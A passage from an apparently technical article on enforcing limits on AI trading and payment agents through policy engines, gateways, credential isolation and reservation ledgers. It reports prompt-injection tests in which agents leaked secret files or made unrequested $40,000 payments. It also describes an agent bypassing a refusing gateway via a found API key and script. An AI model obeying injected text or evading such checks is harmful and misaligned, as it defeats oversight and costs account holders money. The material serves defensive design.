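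The study's figures don't show that the policies were right to block what they did. Across the three setups that the researchers replayed, agents tried to write to a medical record in 259 runs on ordinary tasks, and the policies blocked 253. A one-line policy that refused all writing would have blocked all 259. The researchers acknowledge that they set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, so the study leaves open whether a hospital could work with these policies.

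The published code also shows how a translator makes policy when turning a written rule into code. Under one written rule, the agent must retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar version bans requests for more than 50 records at once, a limit that may be sensible but that nothing in the prose implies. According to a comment in the code, the authors chose 50 themselves, and the other team's software had no explicit cap.

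Much of a policy's meaning depends on code outside Cedar. The policy forbids marking a request as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. Ordinary program code decides whether the user did by searching for words such as "rush" and "hurry", then passes Cedar a true or false value. Cedar's tools can check the rule that uses this value, but they don't check the word search. The fund has the same problem with its exposure figure, since its Cedar policy could be correct while the program that adds up positions leaves out an account.

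Yu and colleagues studied translation errors more closely. Their compiler splits a document into clauses and asks a model to match each clause to conditions from a fixed list that people prepared in advance. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produce. A conventional program then checks whether each rule could work at all.

Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 named real tools but had a structural defect, as did 7 of 53 for a retailer. One of the retailer's clauses requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. The same mistake in trading would block every tool call until the agent had fetched the current exposure, including the call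 that fetches it.

After repairs and after the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Extracting the rules with a stronger model still produced two of the same kinds of defect.

With the compiled rules in place, the share of airline changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (36.8% on the looser reading of the confirmation clause) to 2.6%. For the retailer, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before because the rules blocked many of its attempts, but it completed somewhat more of its tasks (47.6% against 39.2%, a difference that could be chance). Of the retailer's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. A missing rule produces no refusals or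 errors, so a firm would find it only by comparing the code with the whole policy document.

### Payments to people the account already knows

The most instructive result for finance comes from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection. In its banking tasks, the agent might open a bill that contains instructions to send money to an attacker. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, a page long, and their compiler turned it into three rules. The main rule allows payments only to recipients whom the account holder has named in the conversation or who already appear in the account's transaction history.

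The attack succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs without the rules and in none with them. The agent still tried to do what the attacker wanted in 122 runs, but the rules blocked it every time. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of runs with Progent, a comparison system in which a language model writes a new policy for each user request. Most of those successes came from requests like "pay the bill", which don't name the recipient and so gave Progent nothing to restrict.

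Even with the rules active, the agent responded to the injected instruction in 8 of 288 runs by making small payments to people already in the transaction history. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and the payments totalled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

Yu and colleagues say that the policy permits these payments, and its sentence about recipients does permit them. But another sentence forbids the agent from making changes that the account holder's own messages don't ask for, and a $10,000 transfer in response to a question seems to violate it. The compiled rule for that sentence didn't catch the transfer because it treats any payment to a known recipient as one the user requested. The fault therefore lies partly in the written policy, which treated everyone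 in the transaction history as trusted, and partly in the compiled rule, which was weaker than the sentence it was meant to enforce. The researchers suggest tying each payment to a specific request for it, but they have not tested this.

The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, which is where an attacker would put one. With no attack, success on the banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though the sample is small enough that this could be chance. In AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, where agents routinely act on links and names they find by reading, similar rules cut success from 90.5% to 14.3%. An agent that pays invoices from new suppliers would probably see a drop closer to the one in messaging.

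These results need some caution because the researchers wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it once after seeing how it performed on tasks without attacks. They also created the fixed list of conditions and have not released the compiler. They did publish the policies and the compiled rules, so outsiders can at least compare the two.

### Tests, automated analysis and proof

A test gives the policy one request and compares the decision with the expected one. Useful tests for the fund include requests at and just above its limits. If exposure is $4.2 million, an $800,000 purchase should pass because it brings exposure exactly to the $5 million limit, and an $800,001 purchase should fail. A request with no exposure figure should also fail. Passing a test shows that the policy gives the right answer for that request, but provides very little evidence about any other.

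Recordings of real behaviour make good tests because they include situations the author didn't think of. Yu and colleagues replayed compiled rules over recordings of agents that had run without those rules. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, one clause required checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model reversed this and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests from successful runs, which exposed the mistake.

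Another common test is to compare two independently written versions of a policy, but this misses errors that both versions share. The airline's policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights but may upgrade the cabin, and the compiled rule blocked the upgrades too. The researchers had misread the clause in the same way when they wrote a reference set of rules by hand, so that set agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on the recorded airline calls, including the mistaken ones.

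Automated analysis covers all possible requests at once. It turns the policy into a logical formula and asks a program called a solver to look for a counterexample. For the fund, an allowed order of value *v* at exposure *e* must satisfy

*v* ≤ 1,000,000 and *e* + *v* ≤ 5,000,000.

To check the exposure cap, the solver searches for values that satisfy both conditions and also make *e* + *v* greater than 5,000,000. The second condition rules out all such values, so the property holds for every request the engine could receive, which no finite set of tests could establish.

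A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. If someone raises the order cap from $1 million to $10 million, the solver can return an order for $1,000,001 that the new version allows and the old one refuses. A reviewer can then see what the edit does, rather than only which characters changed.

However, it checks only what somebody asks it to check. Suppose a reviewer asks whether the fund's policy would ever allow an order with a negative value. It would, because −900,000 is below both caps. A purchase can't have a negative value, but a bug elsewhere could produce such a request, so the policy should require *v* to be greater than zero. The earlier check of the exposure cap was correct but did not reveal this problem.

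A mathematical proof can establish properties too complicated for a solver to settle on its own. People or AI systems write the proof, and a small program checks every step. AWS has proved in this way that Cedar's authoriser denies by default, lets prohibitions override permits and gives the same decision whatever order it evaluates the policies in. These proofs cover only the engine, so they would not reveal that a fund had mistyped its exposure cap.

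Rashie would require a proof for each action. The proposal relies on Lean 4, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and on Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic that writes such proofs. Aristotle would translate a firm's policies into Lean in advance. Each order would then become a mathematical claim and go ahead only if Lean could verify it.

For the fund's $600,000 order, the claim would be that 4,200,000 + 600,000 ≤ 5,000,000. Cedar makes the same comparison, so the proof adds little for a simple cap. It could be more useful for properties that cover every order, or for rules with many interacting conditions.

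*Type-Checked Compliance* reports no experiment of its own. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from AWS's tests of a Lean model of Cedar. The paper asserts, without testing, that its system would make firms "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" and would satisfy Rule 15c3-5. It argues in part that a filter that might sometimes fail cannot be under a broker's "exclusive control", but that phrase concerns who can adjust the controls, which a proof doesn't affect.

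The translation from English is the untested step. When Aristotle makes a logical mistake, Lean rejects the code and Aristotle tries again, which removes many errors. But Lean checks the code only against the formal statement, not against the English sentence. Rashie acknowledges that if an attacker got a forbidden action translated as a permitted one, Lean would approve it. The proposal leaves measuring translation errors to a future trial, in which the system would judge agents' actions after the fact and the firm would compare its verdicts with those of human compliance staff.

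The fund in the earlier example holds $3.7 million of shares and has $500,000 of open orders. Its programmer could define exposure as shares held, leaving out open orders, and validly prove that no purchase the policy allows can bring exposure above $5 million. The policy would still allow the $900,000 purchase, and if every order filled, the fund would hold $5.1 million of shares.

Proving more about this code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the definition. The person who set the limit could find it in a minute from a worked example. Even a compliance officer who can't read Cedar or Lean can say whether the fund should be allowed to buy $900,000 of shares while $500,000 of earlier orders are open.

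## Making every order pass through the check

A policy check can't stop orders that reach the market without passing through it. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a component that avoids this problem, the reference monitor, which approves or refuses each attempt by a program to use a resource. Anderson required that the monitor be invoked every time, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to verify that it works.

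### Anderson's conditions applied to an agent

To make sure the check always runs, the fund has to list every way its agent could cause a trade. The order tool is the obvious one, but an agent that can run code or use a web browser has others. Agents often retry after a refusal, so one might find a route by accident that nobody thought of.

Protection from tampering means that the agent can't edit the policy file, restart the policy engine with different settings or change the engine's data. This is a practical worry with agents that have command-line access, because they routinely edit files. The engine should run under a separate user account or, better, on a separate machine.

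No language model meets the last condition, because nobody can examine billions of parameters and determine how the model will respond to every input. A few pages of policy and a small engine are simple enough to test and prove correct. A second model that reviews the first one's orders may catch mistakes, but it isn't a reference monitor because it can't be verified either.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, set similar requirements for FORGE, their monitor for AI agents. They guarantee that FORGE blocks every action the policy forbids if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and gives the policy accurate facts. They make no assumptions about the model, which may misunderstand its task or act on an attacker's behalf.

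### Where to hold the order

The fund could put its enforcement point in any of five places, and each covers different routes to the market.

| Place | Routes it covers | Routes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Tool calls and web requests made through functions that the check wraps | Connections made in any other way |
| A tool gateway | Every tool call that the gateway relays | A script that contacts the broker directly |
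| The operating system | Everything the agent starts on that machine, including scripts | Activity on other machines, and the details of encrypted orders |
| The broker's order gateway | Every order sent to that broker, from any software | Orders at other brokers |
| The signing-key service | Every transaction that needs that key | Assets under other keys, and ordinary brokerage accounts |

FORGE intercepts actions in the agent's own code. It wraps the functions that run tools and those that two common Python libraries use for web requests, then asks a separate service whether to allow each action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that code can bypass the check by opening a network connection through more basic means.

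A tool gateway is a separate program that relays tool calls, so the agent can't alter it as easily. However, one permitted tool call can start a script that takes many other actions. If the fund lets its agent run Python to analyse prices, the gateway receives a request to run `analysis.py`, but that request doesn't show whether the script also sends an order.

Some tools try to solve this by searching commands for forbidden patterns, which is fragile. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the agent joined several commands into one line, the software compared only the first with its list of forbidden commands.

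The operating system is harder to avoid because every program needs it to open a file or a network connection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts a policy engine in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The engine applies the rules to the agent and every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly. For example, a rule can stop the agent from committing code until the tests have passed, even if the commit happens inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

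On a benchmark of coding rules, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as alternatives such as filtering prompts and matching patterns in tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and slowed a heavier job, compiling an operating-system kernel, by up to 8.4%. If the operator loads rules before the agent starts, the agent can't weaken them. Zheng and colleagues also let agents write their own rules, but those protect only against honest mistakes, because a hijacked agent could write useless ones.

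ActPlane does not inspect file contents, and software normally encrypts an order before the kernel handles it, so a kernel check can't distinguish a $100,000 order from a $1.2 million one. But it could block every connection from the agent's programs to the broker, which would leave the tool gateway as the only route for orders. A rule against one particular program is weaker, because the agent could do the same thing with another.

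Every order to a broker has to pass through that broker's order gateway, so a check there covers orders sent from scripts, browsers and stolen laptops. But the broker can't count the fund's exposure elsewhere, and it will apply the fund's list of permitted shares only if the fund supplies the list and the broker agrees to use it.

Tokenised assets are shares, bonds or other claims recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The owner moves them by signing a transaction with a private key, often without a broker. Some issuers build transfer restrictions into their tokens. Without such restrictions, the ledger accepts any valid transaction signed with the key, so the service that holds the key is the last place where the fund can stop a transfer.

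That service also has to determine what each signature would authorize. On many blockchains, an owner can sign a standing permission that lets another program move tokens later without using the key again. A policy that checks only transfers would let such a permission through, so the policy should treat the permission as a transfer of the full amount it allows.

### Who holds the credentials

Suppose the fund uses a tool gateway, but a settings file on the agent's machine contains an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to the broker. The agent proposes a $900,000 purchase, and the gateway refuses it because of the exposure cap. The agent then finds the key and writes a ten-line script that bypasses the gateway and sends the same order straight to the broker. The broker accepts the order because the key is valid, even though the gateway correctly refused it.

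The fund can prevent this by giving the key only to the gateway. The agent sends a request with no credential, and the gateway adds the key after the policy engine allows the order. FORGE can do this for web requests. The ten-line script would now fail at the broker, so an unforeseen route around the gateway would do much less damage. The fund can also test this by sending the broker an order from the agent's machine that bypasses the gateway. If the broker accepts the order, a working credential has leaked.

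Besides the order key, a saved browser login, a key for a second broker or access to the mailbox that receives password resets can let the agent bypass the check. If the agent needs market data, the fund can give it a separate read-only key.

Robinhood's separate agent accounts are an exception. The agent's credential works without a gateway, but the broker applies the spending limit to every order made with it.

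A gateway also has to identify which agent sent each request. In FORGE, the policy engine itself verifies the requester's certificate, token or key. If it accepted a name from the agent's software, a hijacked agent could impersonate one with higher limits. Whoever controls the gateway's machine could still steal the broker key, which is one reason to release the key only to software that has passed attestation.

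### What prompt injection can change

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give those parts priority, but the model may not always follow this learned preference. A sentence in a news article can therefore act as an instruction if it resembles one closely enough.

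Palumbo and colleagues tested this with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, that could read files and send email. They asked it to summarise an outside document and email the summary, but the document contained text that presented sending secret files to an outsider as part of a compulsory audit. The agent sent the files in all five trials, despite an instruction in its prompt not to leak data. With FORGE enforcing rules about who may receive what, no secret files leaked in five trials under each of three policy settings, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time.

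The planted text may have persuaded the model just as thoroughly in the protected trials. But FORGE based its decision on how sensitive the files were, where the document came from and who would receive the email, and the text could not change any of these.

The same reasoning applies to the fund. The policy allows a set of orders that depends on the limits, current exposure and the list of permitted shares. A planted article can change which order the agent requests, but not which orders the policy allows. With exposure at $4.2 million, the worst single purchase it can cause is $800,000 of the least suitable share on the list. That could still be a bad purchase, just as the payments to known recipients in Yu and colleagues' banking tests were harmful but allowed.

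This protection works only while the attacker can't influence the policy's inputs. If a rule uses another language model to judge whether a trade looks sensible, and that model sees the same article, the article may influence its judgment too. A rule in one of FORGE's policies checks whether the user requested this kind of action by reading only the user's original request, so text that arrives later can't count as consent.

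### Correct decisions on false facts

The exposure figure has to come from records that the agent can't write to, and other facts, such as prices, need similar care. Suppose the agent asks to buy 18,000 shares and reports the price as $40. The engine calculates an order value of $720,000, which would bring exposure to $4.92 million, and allows the purchase. The real price is $50, so the order is worth $900,000 and exposure reaches $5.1 million. The engine applied its rules correctly to a false price. An attacker might have caused the error, or the model might have used last month's price.

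The remedy depends on the kind of fact:

- **Share and quantity.** The agent has to supply these, because they are its request. The gateway must send the broker exactly the order that the engine checked.
- **Price.** The gateway should take this from a market data feed. One exception is the maximum price on a purchase order. The broker won't pay more than that, so quantity times maximum price is a true upper bound (before fees), whatever the agent believes.
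- **Payee.** The agent should choose a supplier from a register, and the gateway should look up the account number. Otherwise the agent could pair an approved supplier's name with somebody else's account.

Some decisions need evidence that is harder to look up, such as proof that a manager approved a trade. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) propose that each rule formally list the types of evidence it requires. The software checks whether each item comes from an authoritative source, is current, has a trusted signature and agrees with the other evidence.

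Only acceptable evidence of the right type meets a requirement, so ten news articles can't replace a missing approval. As in Cedar, a matching prohibition blocks the action even if another rule allows it. Otherwise, VeriWeave sends the action to a person if evidence is missing, a rule calls for review or no rule matches, and allows it if none of these conditions applies.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the design on 60,000 synthetic cases, some with outdated or forged evidence. The full system wrongly allowed none, but without the evidence requirement it wrongly allowed 28.7%. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same evidence rules as VeriWeave, so removing those rules was bound to increase errors. We can infer little from the figure about how often real agents would submit bad evidence.

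In a second test, two people independently judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again allowed nothing the two judges would have stopped, but it sent human reviewers 30 of the 80 cases the judges would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, also allowed nothing the judges would have stopped, and it made only four errors on the same scenarios. On this set, VeriWeave's stricter approach created more work for reviewers without preventing any more wrong approvals.

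VeriWeave also assumes that nobody has compromised the sources of evidence or their signing keys. A signed position statement will pass every check even if the broker's own records are wrong.

### Tracing what influenced an action

Whether an action is acceptable can depend on where the agent got its information, even when the information is correct. Paying an account number that the user typed is normal, but paying the same number may be fraud if the agent took it from an unexpected email. FORGE, first released in February 2026, can tell these cases apart because it records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier items that may have influenced it. When the model writes a message, FORGE treats everything the model had been given as a possible influence on that message. This overstates the influence, so FORGE tends to block too much rather than too little.

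FORGE's policies use Datalog, the logic language on which Rego builds. This is a simplified version of one rule for controlling where an agent may send things:

```
Deny(a) :- Sends(a), Tainted(a), Destination(a, d), not Anchored(d).
Anchored(d) :- UserRequest(q), contains_identifier(q, d).
Anchored(d) :- KnownDestination(d).
```

The first line denies any action that sends something if untrusted content may have influenced the action and its destination is not "anchored". The other two lines define a destination as anchored if it appears in the user's request or in the operator's own records. A separate rule requires the user to have asked for that kind of action. If the operator had applied this rule to payments, it would probably have stopped the transfers Yu and colleagues observed after a user had only asked a question.

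Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For each control, they ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks containing attacks five times. The table shows results with a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The "tool filter" has a language model choose in advance which tools the task needs. The "strict policy" blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content.

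| Additional control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the policy above | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's own policy stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The tool filter is much simpler and reduced the number of completed tasks by about half as much, but it let through more than three times as many attacks. Which is better depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. For an agent that can move a fund's money, FORGE's policy may well be worth the lost tasks.

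FORGE can increase the number of completed tasks as well as reduce it. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, it raised average success across three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so an agent that has skipped a required step can go back and do it. The τ²-bench tasks also require the agent to follow the rules, whereas in AgentDojo the policy sometimes forbids what the user wants.

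AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked every harmful tool call. After correcting for this, the researchers found 10 successes in 4,745 attacked runs. All 10 were in a travel task where the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its final reply. The reply isn't a tool call, so the monitor never received it.

A check on tool calls therefore doesn't govern what an agent says. The fund's agent could obey every limit and still tell the fund's manager that a risky share is safe, or that an order went through when it didn't. This matters most where a person approves each order, because the agent's description may persuade that person to approve it. So an approval screen should show the order, price and resulting exposure from the gateway's records, separately from the agent's explanation.

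### Checking the agent's program before it runs

Another approach is to let the agent act only by writing programs, and to reject unsafe programs before they run. Zhou and colleagues first published a system of this kind, ELBA, in May 2026. The agent writes in Haskell, a programming language in which every value has a type, such as "number" or "date". A type checker confirms that each function receives the types it expects and that the program uses only permitted kinds of effects, such as certain file or network operations. If the check fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

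A trading firm could use types to make its check unavoidable. In this invented example, `checkOrder` is the only function that can create an `ApprovedOrder`:

```
checkOrder :: Order -> Trading (Maybe ApprovedOrder)
placeOrder :: ApprovedOrder -> Trading ()
```

In the first line, `checkOrder` takes an order and may return an approved one. In the second, `placeOrder` accepts only approved orders. A program that passes an unchecked order to `placeOrder` contains a type error, so it never runs. The agent can still write any calculation for deciding what to buy.

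Types can also prevent some factual errors. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having agents compile lists of academic references. Agents using ELBA could write only entries fetched from a trusted database, and none of their 925 references had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search made such errors in 19 of 1,002 references. A firm could likewise require prices to come from its data feed, although the agent might still fetch the price of the wrong share.

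ELBA's main security test used the workplace-messaging tasks from AgentDojo. The four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all the benchmark's standard attacks even without a policy. But the researchers note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack-testing system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, so newer models may still need external checks.

The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing the agent's instructions with the attacker's whenever part of the agent read planted text. Each model faced 735 attacks. Every model resisted all of them with ELBA's policies on, but only between 425 and 621 with the policies off. The benchmark had scored 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed each one and found only a scoring error.

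The models again completed fewer tasks with the policies in place. Under these attacks, they completed 294 to 351 of 735 tasks with the policies and 494 to 558 without them. In a separate test with no attack, they completed 8 to 10 of 21 with the policies and 14 to 18 without.

The fund's dollar caps should avoid most of these task failures. FORGE and ELBA completed fewer tasks largely because their policies restrict what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, and many office tasks consist of reading a message and acting on it. A cap on order size applies regardless of where the idea for an order came from, so it blocks only orders that are too large. A fund that also wanted to stop its agent from trading on planted news would face the same trade-off as FORGE and ELBA.

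ELBA's guarantee also covers only programs that pass through its type checker. If the agent could start an ordinary Python script on the same machine and find a broker key there, it could place orders without going through the type checker.

### What published trading agents leave out

Academic designs for trading agents mostly lack enforcement outside the model. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed papers on 15 such designs in September 2026. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and the most widely used design, TradingAgents, takes over four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. None described both recording where information came from and confirming it with a second source before trading on it.

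Some designs do include risk management. TradingAgents has a team of risk-managing agents that can overrule risky decisions, but they are also language models and work by debating with the other agents. TradingGroup offers configurable stop-losses, which are rules for selling a position once it has lost a certain amount. Wang and Saxena gave six of the 15 designs partial credit for containing losses, and none full credit.

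They also examined the released code, which was available for seven of the designs. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Two run model-written code on the host machine without isolating it, so the code could reach any files and credentials available to the program. Four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes, such as the risk agent in QuantAgent.

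These findings describe publications, and a company using one of the designs may have added its own controls. "No credit" means only that the paper gives no evidence of a control. The code review relied on a language model to label the evidence, but its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and the researchers checked the most important paths with conventional pattern searches.

None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, which partly excuses the missing limits. But the published code has no enforcement point either, so whoever adds a broker connection will also have to add one.

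## Limits that depend on earlier and simultaneous orders

A stateless check keeps no information between orders. It can enforce the running example's $1 million order cap, because each order contains all the information the check needs, but it can't enforce the $5 million exposure cap. Fourteen purchases of $60,000 would each be within both limits on their own, but together they take exposure from $4.2 million to $5.04 million.

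Some component therefore has to keep a running total. In the Cedar version of the fund's policy, the engine is stateless, so the gateway looks up the exposure and passes it in. This works only if the figure is still accurate when the order goes out.

### Two orders at the same moment

Suppose exposure is $4.2 million and two purchases of $600,000, A and B, reach the gateway a few milliseconds apart.

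1. The gateway looks up exposure for A and gets $4.2 million.
2. It looks up exposure for B and also gets $4.2 million, because A hasn't changed anything yet.
3. The engine allows A, which would bring exposure to $4.8 million.
4. The engine allows B for the same reason.
5. The gateway sends both orders, and exposure reaches $5.4 million.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order of the steps. If the gateway had finished A before it started B, the engine would have refused B. The policy contains no mistake, and rerunning it on the two decision records would return "allow" both times.

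A person entering orders by hand will rarely cause this, but an AI agent easily can, since many models can request several tool calls in one response and the surrounding program may run them in parallel. A fund may also have several agents trading from one account.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, studied the same fault in agents' spending on language model calls. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about agent software, and 11 entries in the catalogue involve several agents drawing on one budget at once. In an experiment that reproduced this race, agents overspent in all 30 runs without coordination and in none of the 30 runs with a counter that only one agent could use at a time. Khan, an independent researcher, designed the test to provoke the race and searched specifically for incidents, so the preprint doesn't show how often this happens in practice.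 But it suggests that ordinary code for running agents in parallel doesn't protect against the race by itself.

### Reserving room before sending

The remedy is to make the check and the update of the total one step that no other order can interrupt. The gateway keeps a ledger of positions held and money reserved for open orders, and exposure is the sum of the two. Each purchase then goes through these steps:

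1. **Lock.** The gateway locks the ledger, so other orders have to wait.
2. **Reserve.** The engine checks the order against current exposure. If the order passes, the gateway adds its full value to the reserved amount. Either way, the gateway unlocks the ledger.
3. **Send.** The gateway sends the approved order to the broker.
4. **Confirm.** When shares trade, the gateway moves their value from "reserved" to "held".
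5. **Release.** When the broker reports that it has rejected or cancelled the order, or that the order has expired, the gateway removes whatever is still reserved.

The lock is held only during the calculation. The order may stay open for hours, but other orders can go ahead in the meantime because the reservation already accounts for it.

In the table below, order A is for 12,000 shares at no more than $50 each. The fund starts with no open orders. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

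| Event | Held | Reserved | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | 4.20 | 0 | 4.20 |
| The gateway reserves room for A | 4.20 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| B arrives and the engine refuses it | 4.20 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
| 5,000 shares of A trade at $50 | 4.45 | 0.35 | 4.80 |
| The agent asks to cancel the rest of A | 4.45 | 0.35 | 4.80 |
| 2,000 more shares trade before the cancellation takes effect | 4.55 | 0.25 | 4.80 |
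| The broker confirms that it has cancelled the last 5,000 | 4.55 | 0 | 4.55 |

The cancellation is the easiest part to get wrong. If the gateway had released the $350,000 as soon as the agent asked to cancel, it could have approved a new purchase of $550,000. After that purchase, the 2,000 shares that traded late would have taken the fund to $5.1 million.

If shares trade below the maximum price, the gateway records what the fund paid and releases the difference. An order with no maximum price has no firm upper bound on its cost, so the fund has to reserve an estimate plus a margin, or refuse the order. Generous margins tie up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what the model calls ended up costing, partly because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. The cost of a share order with a maximum price is much easier to bound.

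Sell orders need reservations too. If the fund holds 10,000 shares and two orders to sell all of them arrive together, it could sell 10,000 shares it doesn't own. The gateway should therefore reserve the shares for the first order it processes. It also shouldn't free up room under the exposure cap until the sale has happened, because the order may never be filled.

Sometimes the broker's reply gets lost, and the gateway can't tell whether the order arrived. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental system for running agents that handles this general problem. The system reserves finite allowances before it sends an action to an outside service. If a crash leaves the outcome unclear, it records the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action. It never treats a missing reply as proof that the action didn't happen. In the fund's case, the gateway would keep the $600,000 reserved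 and ask the broker whether it has an order with that identifier, because sending the order again could buy the shares twice.

Reservations don't protect against rising prices, so the gateway also has to keep revaluing the positions. A fund that wants some slack could stop buying at $4.7 million, so that prices would have to rise about 6% before it exceeded the limit.

### Several agents, brokers and venues

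One ledger can serve any number of agents and brokers, as long as every order passes through the gateway that keeps the ledger. It also works well when brokers report slowly, because even if a trade is reported ten minutes late, the ledger counts the order in full throughout the delay.

The ledger has to count every order that could trade, even those the agent plans to cancel. Suppose an agent sends the same $600,000 purchase to three venues, planning to cancel two as soon as one trades. All three could trade before the cancellations take effect, so the gateway would need to reserve $1.8 million to accept all three. Starting from $4.2 million, it should refuse the second and third orders. The ledger also misses trades that bypass the gateway, such as a purchase that the fund's manager makes by telephone. The fund can find these by regularly comparing its ledger with its brokers' records.

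Sometimes a single ledger isn't practical. The fund might run gateways in New York and London where checking with each other before each order would take too long, or two outside managers might each trade part of its money through their own systems. The fund can still enforce the $5 million cap by dividing it in advance, for example into $3 million for New York and $2 million for London. The two gateways then can't approve more than $5 million in purchases between them, even though they don't communicate.

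Splitting the limit can leave part of it unused. If New York has used $2.9 million, it must refuse a $200,000 purchase even if London has $1 million to spare. London can transfer some of its allowance, but it must lower its own limit before New York raises its limit. Otherwise, the two limits would briefly add up to more than $5 million. If the message between them is lost, some allowance is unavailable until somebody restores it, which is inconvenient but can't push the total above $5 million.

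*Concordat* (2026) describes software for coordinating language-model agents that divides budgets in this way. When one agent hands work to another, the software takes the new agent's allowance of tokens, tool calls or dollars out of the first agent's, so the two can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over minus $100 would have increased the first agent's allowance by $100. The next version fixed this mistake, which was the same kind as allowing a negative order value in the fund's Cedar policy.

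### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

How far can this approach go? Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens", and they meet three conditions:

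- **One run is enough to judge.** Whether a run of the program complies doesn't depend on what the program might have done in other runs.
- **Violations are permanent.** If a sequence of steps *τ* breaks the policy, so does *τ* followed by any further steps *σ*.
- **Violations happen at a definite point.** If a run breaks the policy, it has already done so after some finite number of steps.

The rule "no purchase may take exposure above $5 million" meets all three. It depends on earlier orders, but Schneider's monitors can enforce it because they can have memory. He describes them as automata, machines that move between states as they read each step and reject any step for which they have no valid move. For the fund, the state is the current exposure. A $600,000 purchase moves it from $4.2 million to $4.8 million. The monitor would then reject a second $600,000 purchase, because it would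 take exposure to $5.4 million.

An obligation is different because a later step can correct a violation. Suppose the fund must hedge every purchase of European shares against a fall in the euro by agreeing to sell euros later at a price fixed today. The fund is out of compliance between the purchase and the hedge, but if the monitor stopped the agent at this point, the hedge would never happen and the violation would become permanent. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

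Adding a deadline to a requirement doesn't make it enforceable. "Hedge within ten minutes" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, but the failure consists of time passing, which no monitor can prevent. Schneider pointed out this gap between safety and enforceability. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) closed it by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In this framework, a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block logins, but it can't enforce "every request must lead to a delivery within three time units".

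The fund's gateway can observe price moves and the passage of time, but it cannot prevent either. As a result, some rules that sound alike are very different to enforce.

| Rule | Can refusing orders enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No purchase may take exposure above $5 million | Yes, because the gateway can block the purchase |
| Exposure must never be above $5 million | No, because prices can rise without an order |
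| No purchases for ten minutes after a loss of $100,000 | Yes, because the gateway can observe the loss and block purchases |
| Hedge every European purchase within ten minutes | No, because refusing orders doesn't produce a hedge |

A fund can often replace an obligation with a cap that achieves much of the same effect. Under the rule "no further European purchases while more than $300,000 of European shares are unhedged", an agent that fails to hedge soon has to stop buying European shares. The shares it already holds remain unhedged, but the rule limits how many it can accumulate.

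### Monitors that hold, insert or alter actions

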